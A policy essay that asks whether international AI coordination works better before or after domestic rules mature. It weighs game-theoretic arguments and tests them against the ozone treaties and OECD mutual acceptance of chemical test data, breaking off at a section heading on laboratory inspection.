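# Does global AI coordination work better before or after domestic rules mature?

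## The two arguments about timing

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement through which governments align their conduct towards the technology, from a shared declaration to a binding treaty. Domestic rules are the laws and regulations that bind people and firms inside one jurisdiction, with the European Union (EU) treated here as one. Work on both started at almost the same time. In late 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies released a nonbinding code of conduct for AI developers, 28 countries pledged at a summit in Britain to cooperate on AI's risks, and EU lawmakers reached political agreement on the AI Act, the EU's general law on the technology.

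That overlap started an argument about whether national law or international agreement should come first. People who want national law first expect an early agreement to lock in vague or weak standards. People who want agreement first expect delay to entrench competition between states until no text is acceptable to all of them. Governments have faced the same choice over ozone-depleting chemicals, chemical safety tests, genetically modified crops, digital trade, cybercrime and bank capital. Those six cases, and four from AI, can be used to test both predictions.

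### Stages of law and forms of agreement

A country's rules on a subject can be at one of four stages of maturity: none, voluntary, enacted or enforced. At the "none" stage, general law on fraud or negligence still applies. "Voluntary" covers published promises that no court will enforce, and most AI risk management was at this stage at the start of 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. In these frameworks, a company explains how it will find and limit severe risks from its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

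"Enacted" means that binding law exists but its duties do not yet apply, or no regulator has yet used it. In April 2024 the Hoover Institution (2024), a research centre at Stanford, reported that the AI Act would come into force later that year and give developers up to two years to comply. "Enforced" means that regulators inspect firms and penalise those that break the rules. The step from enacted to enforced is easy to underestimate. Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, note that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at $527 billion.

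Agreements between states vary at least as much as national laws do. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) borrow a scale from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, which rates commitments by how precise they are, how legally binding they are, and whether a third party has the power to interpret and apply them. An agreement can rank high on one measure and low on another. For example, a legally binding treaty may be worded too generally to constrain its members, and a technical standard may be very precise but have no legal force.

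Soft law consists of written commitments that are not legally binding. States can agree on them quickly and revise them easily, but these commitments do less to deter cheating. Binding law makes promises more credible, but it limits states' freedom of action and is harder to adapt when circumstances change. A framework convention, such as the 1992 climate convention, is meant to combine some advantages of both. It is a binding treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves the concrete duties to later treaties, called protocols. A treaty binds states only once it enters into force, usually after a set number of them have ratified it, so years can pass between signature and effect.

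Countries can therefore coordinate both before and after their domestic rules mature. A state with no AI law can sign a declaration this year and a protocol ten years later, when its inspectors know the subject well. Similarly, Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommend an informal international body for AI that begins with recommendations and guidelines and considers binding rules once governments understand the problem better.

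### National rules first

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who moved to Stanford, gave this position its best-known title in December 2023, when she published *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation* in *Foreign Affairs*. At a 2024 Hoover Institution conference, she said that countries with strong AI development must first build their own regulatory frameworks. She also said that only 35 of the world's roughly 200 countries had the computing power to develop large language models. If so, working laws in a few dozen countries would reach nearly every developer, and a universal treaty would add less than its supporters suppose.

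The case for waiting is that negotiators who have no tested rule to copy must either invent one or use general words. Although Erdélyi and Goldsmith favour early coordination, they supply much of the evidence for this worry. They note that parties seeking a compromise often choose vague language or leave delicate issues open, and that national authorities then implement the same text in conflicting ways. They also hold that a country's acceptance of an international rule depends most on how well the rule fits its existing institutions and reforms. A country without AI regulators does not yet have the institutions that an AI rule would need to fit.

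Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, adds an argument about speed. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes laws that identify risky models by the amount of computation used to train them. Legislators drafted many of these laws before developers began making reasoning models, which get heavy extra training after the initial run. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. A parliament can correct such a mistake in a session. Changing a treaty requires the consent of the other parties, so the same mistake may stay in place for decades, a problem known as lock-in.

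Ball does not reject diplomacy, but he saw no path to global governance in 2025, with the United States and China at odds over almost everything. He wanted the United States to work on domestic practices that other countries could adopt. He writes that "narrow windows" for cooperation may open, and that the United States is most likely to use them if it already has practices that demonstrably work. As one such practice, he proposes that private bodies licensed by the government audit AI developers once a year. Developers who pass would gain protection from lawsuits over what their users do with the models. Ball expects private bodies to work across borders more easily than ministries do.

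Other sceptics of treaties hold similar but distinct views. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, call attempts to consolidate international AI governance premature and prefer today's scattered efforts. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) favour American leadership in innovation over more treaties. They object to AI treaties at any date, so better domestic law would not answer their objection.

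The weakest part of Ball's plan is its reliance on exporting domestic rules. Chatham House's researchers find that the Brussels effect, in which firms and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because the EU market is large, has yet to appear in AI. If no country's rules spread abroad, waiting for domestic rules to mature produces several national systems that each work at home but do not match.

### Agreement first

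Erdélyi and Goldsmith want governments to engage early for this reason, before they develop diverging policies that "may be hard to rescind without political damage". For example, suppose two states each choose a testing standard for AI products. If the standards match, each state earns 3, because firms test once and sell in both markets. If they differ, each earns 1. Before either state has a rule, agreeing on a standard costs nothing and earns each of them 2 more than differing would. Now suppose each has written its own standard into law and trained inspectors on it, and replacing it would cost 2.5. A state that switched to the other's standard would end up with 0.5 (3 minus 2.5), less than the 1 it earns by keeping its own, so neither switches.

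The barrier is lower than it looks, though, because the states can bargain. When one switches, the other gains 2, so a payment to the switcher of between 0.5 and 2 would leave both better off. Trade negotiators often strike bargains like this. Mutual recognition, under which each country accepts the other's tests in place of its own, may capture much of the gain without either country switching.

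A harder problem for early agreement is that the states may settle on the wrong standard. Suppose they are equally likely to pick a good one, worth 3 to each state, or a bad one, worth x, and can never change it. Early agreement is then worth 1.5 plus half of x on average. If waiting always ends in a mismatch, worth 1, early agreement is better unless x is below −1, meaning the shared standard does real damage. But Ball thinks waiting can end better, with one country's proven rule spreading to others. If that has an even chance of happening, waiting is worth 2 on average, and early agreement is better only if x is above 1, meaning a bad common standard is still better than having none in common. Much of the dispute therefore depends on guesses about how bad a premature standard would be and how often good national rules spread by themselves.

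Matching is the easy case, because neither state gains by deviating once they agree. Safety rules that slow a country's developers create a different problem. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that states with less regulation might gain a competitive edge and set off a race to the bottom. In such a regulatory race, each state keeps its rules loose for fear that others will gain from its restraint. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats this race as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model in which two parties each pursue their own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each cell in the table gives state A's payoff, then state B's.

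| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A lax | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A state gets a higher payoff from lax rules whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is strict, and 2 instead of 0 if the other is lax. Both states therefore choose lax rules and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were strict. A strict national law does not solve this, however mature it is, because a state that passes one alone gets 0 until the other follows. Both will stay strict only if a state that goes lax alone faces a penalty above 1, which would reduce its payoff from 4 to below 3.

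The penalty could come from trade restrictions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international body certifies states, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. It also cites a finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. A very large market might impose this penalty alone by shutting out products that break its rules, so domestic law that reaches abroad can partly substitute for a treaty.

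Even a large enough penalty does not guarantee that states will be strict. With a penalty of 1.5, a lone lax state earns 2.5, so each state does best to be strict if the other is. But if the other is lax, each still does best to be lax too, earning 2 instead of 0. This is what economists call a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them join in. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think global AI competition already looks like a stag hunt. If they are right, states need assurance about each other more than they need punishment, and an early declaration could be useful even without legal force.

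Strict rules are also easier to sustain when the choice repeats. If the two states face the same choice every year, and each would respond to a single defection by staying lax for good, then staying strict is the better choice for any state that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. This holds only if each can see the other cheat and no single year decides the contest. Chatham House's researchers describe a competition in which both powers believe that the winner of "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, would hold an advantage no rival could match. A government that believes this has little reason to value next year's payoff.

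The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on extreme risks from AI, makes the most urgent case for early agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition led by both countries that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10^22.

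Their reasons for acting quickly are technical, and better national law would not remove them. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which would put it below the monitoring threshold. Chips are also spreading to more places, and states may start to build secret facilities. Once somebody has trained a system that can do catastrophic harm, inspectors must also control how people run it, which requires far more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing and offer a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

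They also acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, put sensitive information at risk through inspections, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near, or that it threatens human survival, will find these drawbacks hard to justify. Scholefield and colleagues argue from more ordinary premises for a treaty that would set a computation threshold and require audits above it. They reason that checking compliance will probably require several countries because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, that harm from AI will cross borders, and that without cooperation, competition may lead states to neglect safety.

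Objectors often say that nobody yet knows what an AI treaty would contain. Advocates of early talks reply that negotiators seldom know this when they start, and that a shared aim matters more than finished clauses. Nuclear arms control developed in stages, with a partial test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, limits on strategic arms from 1972 and New START in 2010. The pandemic agreement that governments proposed in 2021 ended in mostly general commitments, which the advocates attribute to its sponsors never settling its purpose.

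The nuclear example is weaker evidence about timing than it seems, because governments owned the weapons and could comply by giving orders to their own forces. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a state can keep a promise about it only if its domestic law binds them. Signing early without a way to check compliance has also gone badly before. Philip Zelikow of the Hoover Institution told the 2024 conference that with catastrophic risks "doing it before is better", but he also recalled that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran one of the largest programmes ever to develop them. American intelligence took nearly twenty years to prove that the programme existed.

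### The dilemma of control and the wait for a crisis

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can still control a young technology but cannot foresee its harms, and that by the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. National legislators face this dilemma as well as diplomats, so it does not by itself favour coordinating before or after domestic rules mature, but it does favour early commitments that are easy to revise.

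Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks both camps misjudge how agreements come about. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he points out that the naval arms race after the First World War went on for years despite good arguments against it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need of more ships. He expects AI agreements to come about the same way, as narrow deals made in reaction to a cyberattack, an engineered pathogen or a ruinous arms race. Preventive treaties fail, in his view, partly because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation and almost failed once heads of government took an interest, and a treaty would go through several such shifts while it was being negotiated.

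Chatham House researchers reach a similar conclusion from the state of world politics. They argue that the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential models. Lasting governance may therefore emerge only when a crisis makes inaction clearly worse than coordination. The US-China talks of 2026 are directly relevant to this argument.

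Leicht raises the main objection to this route himself. Leaders who negotiate in an emergency push experts aside, as he says they did at Versailles in 1919, and the resulting treaty destabilised Europe for decades. His preferred model is the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It was narrow and won Chinese and Russian support, but it did not last either. It also fits his category poorly, because it aimed to prevent a bomb that Iran did not have. If Scher and colleagues are right about the worst risks, the crisis that persuades governments to coordinate could be one from which nobody recovers.

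Leicht wants modular proposals ready before an emergency. This brings him close to Ball, because the tested domestic practice Ball favors could be among those proposals. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty now, but they concede that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents. On this reading, the maturity of national rules affects the quality of an agreement more than its timing.

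### Four questions for each case

Cases from other fields can help us choose between these views only if we ask the same questions about each one. We also need to select the cases carefully, because a list of treaties leaves out failed negotiations and so makes negotiation look more successful than it is.

1. How mature were the leading states' rules at signature? The leading states are those that produce most of the thing in question, and their stage matters more than the average of all the signatories.

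2. How precise and how binding was the text? Schaake's side should expect early agreements to be vague. A fair test of precision is whether an inspector could tell a breach from compliance by reading the words.

3. Did the parties later tighten it, and how fast? An early, weak text that states strengthen within a few years vindicates early agreement. One that stands unchanged while the technology moves on is the lock-in that the other side fears. Where a shock came just before the tightening, Leicht's explanation deserves a hearing as well.

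4. Did the main producers join, and did they comply? Because lax rules always pay more in the race, this is the question on which an agreement among the willing is likeliest to fail.

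## The ozone treaties

The treaties that protect the ozone layer are the best-known example of governments starting with a weak agreement and strengthening it, so people who want a framework convention on AI often cite them. But the United States restricted the chemicals at issue nine years before the main treaty, so people who think domestic rules should come first can cite them too.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, are stable and do not burn, so by the early 1970s manufacturers were using them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability made CFCs dangerous, because they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen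 atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone, so one atom can destroy thousands of molecules. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the danger was still a hypothesis, and nobody had measured any ozone loss.

### National bans and a treaty without cuts

The US Congress opened hearings before the end of the year, and a White House task force called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern". According to Roger Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Congress first dealt with "nonessential" uses, meaning those with readily available substitutes. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Sweden, Norway and Canada introduced similar bans over the next few years.

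The European Community, the EU's predecessor, chose weaker limits. In 1980 it told its members to stop adding capacity to make the two main CFCs and to cut the use of these CFCs in aerosols by 30% from the 1976 level. European factories were running well below capacity, so they could still raise output a good deal under the capacity limit.

When the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) opened treaty talks in 1982, these national choices became rival proposals. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries came to favour a worldwide aerosol ban, while the Community favoured a worldwide cap on capacity. Each side asked the other to adopt what it had already done at home, which would have cost the proposer almost nothing. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's worry about diverging national policies fits these talks well. The negotiators had two tested models from existing rules, but neither side would accept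 the other's.

Governments settled for the Vienna Convention, which they adopted on 22 March 1985. It obliged its parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer and to share research and data, but it required no cuts in any chemical. The governments also agreed to keep negotiating a protocol on CFCs, with 1987 as the target. Two months later, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, a loss now known as the ozone hole.

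### What the Montreal Protocol required

On 16 September 1987, two and a half years after Vienna, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. National rules were still patchy. The United States had an enforced ban on aerosols but no limits on refrigeration, foam or solvents. The Community had its loose cap, and most other countries had nothing binding. The preamble of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities in 1988, notes the precautionary measures that some countries and regions had already taken, but those measures did not cover most of what the treaty limited.

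The Protocol limits each country's total production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone destroyed by a tonne of it relative to a tonne of CFC-11, a common refrigerant and foaming agent. To calculate its production level, a country multiplies the tonnes it makes of each chemical by that chemical's potential and adds the results. Its consumption level is production plus imports minus exports. For example, a country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 (0.8) has a production level of 140. If it exports 40 tonnes of the CFC-11, its consumption level is 100. Because the limits apply to the total, each government could choose which CFCs to cut first and whether to use taxes, quotas or bans.

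The limits covered five CFCs and three halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers). Each party had to hold its CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut them to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. It had to hold its halons at the 1986 level from 1992 but did not have to cut them. Producers could exceed their limits by 10 to 15% to supply developing countries. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay its cuts by ten years.

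Negotiators also adapted the text to national arrangements. One clause let a country count factories already under construction if its legislation had provided for them before 1987, which suited the Soviet Union's five-year plan. Another let the European Community's members meet their consumption limits jointly. The 1986 baseline also helped the Community, which still used a lot of CFCs in aerosols and could make easy cuts there, while the United States had made those cuts years earlier and got no credit.

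All this made the Protocol far more precise than the Convention, and it was also binding. Its main gap was enforcement, since the signatories left the procedure for dealing with violators to be decided at their first meeting.

### How the parties tightened it

An ordinary amendment to the Montreal Protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so it can take years and leave countries under different rules. The Protocol also has a faster process, called adjustment, for chemicals already on its list.

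1. Panels of experts assess the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends proposed changes to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. In the 1987 version, if they could not, two-thirds of those voting could decide, provided they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption.
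4. The treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies every party, and the change normally binds all of them six months later. No parliament has to ratify it, and voting against it gives no exemption.

The 1987 text also made the limits harder to weaken than to strengthen. The 50% cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore protect the cut.

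The parties first used the procedure in London on 29 June 1990. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a full phase-out by 2000 and did the same for halons, with an exception for essential uses. The adjustments bound every party from 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. The parties also agreed in London to control new chemicals, but this required an ordinary amendment, which did not enter into force until August 1992. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the CFC deadline forward to 1996. That change bound all parties from 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

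The table gives the CFC consumption each version allowed a developed country at the start of the year, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Year | Montreal 1987 | London 1990 | Copenhagen 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

London loosened the limit for 1993 and 1994 by dropping the 20% cut in exchange for steeper cuts later, so total allowed use is a better comparison. From mid-1993 to the end of 2000, the Montreal schedule would have let a country use 5.25 times the CFCs it used in 1986. London reduced that to 2.95 times, and Copenhagen to one. The parties had cut the allowance for that period by about four-fifths within little more than five years of signing the Montreal Protocol.

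Alarming news helped. In March 1988 a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern hemisphere. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced the same month that it would stop making CFCs. This supports Leicht's view that governments act on shocks. Leicht also expects emergencies to push experts aside, but in this case the expert panels had a fixed role. The London decision was formally based on their assessments, and governments could act on the findings without a new treaty.

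### Why countries joined and whether they complied

Solving the prisoner's dilemma described earlier requires a penalty for states that stay lax while others are strict, and the Protocol imposed one through trade. Within a year of its entry into force on 1 January 1989, parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, exports to non-parties no longer reduced a country's consumption figure, so the country in the example above would be back at 140 if it sold its 40 tonnes to a non-party. The parties also agreed to list products containing CFCs and ban their import from non-parties, and to study whether they could do the same for goods made with CFCs. Non-parties that could show they were complying were exempt.

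These measures hurt outsiders more as membership grew, so they were weakest at the start. A country that joined early risked bearing the limits while its competitors stayed out. The Protocol reduced this risk by taking effect only after at least 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for two-thirds of 1986 consumption, which gave countries the kind of assurance they need in a stag hunt.

Trade limits did less to persuade large developing countries that could make CFCs for their own markets. For these countries, money was probably the decisive offer. In 1987 the richer parties had promised only to "facilitate" aid. In London they created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An executive committee runs the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects,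 according to *Expanding the Watch* by the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

Every UN member, including the main producers, has now ratified the Protocol, and the secretariat says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. But in 2018 scientists reported, based on atmospheric measurements, that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although no country was reporting any production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again. Atmospheric monitoring still has gaps, and at the November 2026 meeting the parties could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal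 trade.

Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), WMO reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the new edition, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published, and the core report is due at the end of 2026.

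The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because strong winds around the pole kept the air inside unusually cold over a wide area. A long-time NASA ozone scientist quoted by NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, estimates that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger, roughly an eighth of its maximum size, if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

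The Protocol's negotiators exempted from its limits ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. They assumed that only about 0.5% would escape, but *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Rising feedstock emissions, along with debris from spacecraft, could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production, so ending it would probably take a full amendment. Sceptics of early agreement predict this kind of lock-in, though this case is small and the treaty is otherwise unusually easy to revise.

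### Did the empty treaty help?

Supporters of early agreement credit the sequence for the ozone treaties' success. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from the American environmental law institute IGSD, quotes a 2026 declaration that sums up the treaty's culture as "start and strengthen". The Vienna Convention did contribute to what came later by supplying a secretariat, an amendment procedure and an agreed next step, so that in 1986 governments could argue about CFCs without first arguing about where and how to meet.

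The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so its legal duties cannot have produced the Protocol. UNEP had also been running talks since 1982, which would have given governments a forum without the Convention. The ozone hole would very likely still have brought them back to negotiations, perhaps a year or two later.

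The step from Montreal to London is better evidence for starting with a treaty and strengthening it later. The Montreal Protocol's cuts were too small, but it had exact definitions, a baseline year, scheduled reviews and a way to bind dissenters. The parties later changed mostly the numbers and the list of chemicals. A vague declaration would have given them much less to build on.

### Or did American rules and the threat of more?

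Other accounts start with US domestic regulation. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that CFCs from refrigeration and other uses endangered the public. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, an environmental group's account of its own campaign, the Clean Air Act then required the agency to regulate. When the Reagan administration did not, NRDC sued and won a settlement that set a deadline for a decision on domestic CFC production. American companies now faced possible limits that would not apply to their foreign competitors, which gave them and the administration a reason to want a treaty.

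DuPont's behaviour fits this explanation. The company looked for substitutes in the 1970s, while regulation seemed likely. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, asserts that it suspended the work once Reagan took office and the pressure eased. Greenpeace was campaigning against the company, so its account of the motive needs some caution. But Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, finds that the same management was in charge throughout, so a change of managers cannot explain the shifts. In 1986, when regulation seemed likely again, DuPont said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it came out in favour of international limits.

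DuPont changed its position in 1986 in response to a rule that the EPA had not yet written. The aerosol ban, the mature part of American law, had helped cause the deadlock before Vienna. A credible threat of national rules helped the negotiators more than finished rules did, partly because no country yet had its own rules on refrigerators or foam to defend.

People who took part in the talks give credit more widely. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, reminded a Senate committee that Reagan was the first head of state to endorse the Protocol and that the Senate ratified it unanimously. In an earlier address to American physicists, Benedick emphasized the science, tracing the theory of ozone depletion from ridicule to proof. Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, also credit consumer boycotts and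 new technology. González used to run the Ozone Secretariat.

The role of the ozone hole is in dispute. In a history of the negotiations, Benedick denied that the hole influenced them, since nobody had proved its cause in 1987. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, say its political impact helped shape the treaty, along with the threat of domestic regulation and DuPont's commercial interests. Both accounts can be right, because the hole may have worried voters and ministers even if the delegates left it off the agenda.

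Commercial interests were unusually favourable to a treaty. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and a few other firms made most of the rest, so a handful of governments could regulate nearly all production. The original patents had expired in the 1940s, and CFCs were becoming less profitable. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that international limits offered DuPont and a few rivals newer and more profitable markets. A purely American ban would have created a smaller market for replacements and left the foreign CFC business to competitors.

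CFC substitutes explain less of the outcome than people often assume. Substitutes for use in spray cans were already available in 1978, which is why those bans came first. For refrigerators and air conditioners, chemists had promising candidates in 1987, but nobody was selling them on a large scale. DuPont had stopped its research on substitutes when it expected no regulation, so the treaty was partly responsible for the substitutes that later made its limits easy to tighten.

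Some of those substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to phase them down. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The same procedures had succeeded again, on a problem the 1987 negotiators were not trying to solve, but they did so in the same industry, and the large producers again had replacements to sell.

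## Shared chemical testing rules

The Montreal Protocol initially covered eight chemicals, whereas governments in the 1970s had to decide what to do about roughly a thousand new ones that companies brought to market every year. Until then, according to *Regulating Chemical Risks and International Trade* (2018), regulators had reviewed products before sale only if they were meant to have biological effects, such as drugs and pesticides. The United States and the European Community both decided to review other new chemicals too, but they wrote very different laws.

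### Two laws and two sets of tests

The first draft of what became the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) would have made companies show that a new chemical met official test standards before they sold it. The Department of Commerce removed the requirement after manufacturers objected, before the bill reached Congress in 1971. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) follows five more years of argument over testing, which ended when Congress passed the Act in 1976 without the requirement. Under the Act, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical and hand over any safety data it already had, but it did not have to produce any. The EPA could order tests only if it found that the existing information was insufficient and that the chemical either would be made in large quantities or might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to show for a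 chemical nobody has tested.

The Community took the opposite approach in September 1979, when it amended its law on dangerous substances for the sixth time. The amendment required manufacturers to notify the authorities at least 45 days before selling a new chemical and to supply the results of a fixed "base set" of tests. Manufacturers could leave out a test that was technically impossible or unnecessary, and the authorities could ask for more tests as sales grew.

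These differences threatened a large trade. Chemicals made up about a tenth of all trade among the industrialised market economies and were worth $100 billion in 1980, according to von Marschall (1982) in *OECD Efforts to Harmonize New Chemicals Testing*. A company that had tested a chemical for one regulator might have to repeat the work for another that wanted, say, a different dose or a longer observation period. Repeating the test would cost money, use more animals and produce little new information.

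When governments agreed on common tests in May 1981, the United States and the European Community had both enacted their laws, but regulators had hardly used them. The EPA had not yet issued a testing rule, and the Community's members were still turning the amendment into national law. Most other industrialised countries had no system for reviewing new chemicals. The case therefore falls between coordination before domestic rules mature and coordination after they do.

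### What the 1981 decision requires

The agreement came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 24 member countries then produced about 80% of the world's chemicals. An early OECD recommendation had raised the possibility that one country could accept another's assessments, and in 1978 the members set up a special programme to develop common testing rules.

On 12 May 1981 the OECD's governing Council adopted its decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* describes a binding rule and a recommendation. Under the binding rule, if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical in line with the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), the other members must accept the data when they assess the chemical. The recommendation is that members use the guidelines and principles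 in their own testing.

A Test Guideline sets out how to measure one property, such as whether a chemical irritates skin, so that laboratories in different countries get comparable results. GLP covers how the laboratory works. It requires a written plan before the study starts, complete records, and archives that an inspector can check. The United States led the expert group that wrote the GLP principles, and the group could use as a model the similar rules that the US Food and Drug Administration had published for drug safety studies in 1976.

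This case gives some support to both arguments about timing. The OECD members agreed before most of them had laws on new chemicals, but they adopted a standard that an American regulator had already written for a related industry, much as Ball hopes other countries will adopt American practices for AI. Many members then copied the OECD's guidelines and principles into their own regulations, word for word or with minor changes.

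The binding part is also precise enough that an inspector could recognise a breach, because a regulator either accepts a qualifying study or does not. A regulator that accepts a study can still disagree with the company about what the results mean.

### One new chemical in three markets

The OECD's 2019 report *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates the value of shared testing rules. A company spends an average of €169,531 and uses 76 animals to test a new industrial chemical, which it typically sells in three regions, Europe, North America and Asia-Pacific.

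Suppose the company does all the tests in Germany. With MAD, the American and Japanese regulators must accept the results, and the cost stays at €169,531. The OECD assumes that without MAD, each of the other two regions would reject 30% of the data because its own test methods differ slightly. The company would then spend another €50,859 in each region, bringing the totals to about €271,250 and 122 animals. MAD saves the company roughly €102,000 and 46 animals on this chemical.

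For pesticides the sums are far larger. A full set of tests costs about €21.5 million, and companies sell a new pesticide in an average of 3.5 regions. If each extra region would otherwise reject 35% of the data, MAD saves nearly €19 million per pesticide. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the OECD chemical safety programme's gross savings of €318 million a year. After the programme's own costs of about €8 million, the net savings are €309 million. The report also counts 32,702 fewer test animals a year for new industrial chemicals alone, including animals spared by computer models that predict toxicity.

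All these estimates depend on the rejection rates, which come from industry surveys about a world without MAD. The OECD calls the rates conservative, since regulators would seldom accept so much data produced by foreign methods. If regulators rejected half of it, the saving on the chemical in the example would rise to €169,531. But without MAD, governments might have made bilateral deals that achieved some of the same savings, and the OECD is assessing its own programme. Even so, the benefits exceed the costs by so much that the conclusion would hold under much less favourable assumptions.

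### Inspecting laboratories and admitting outsiders

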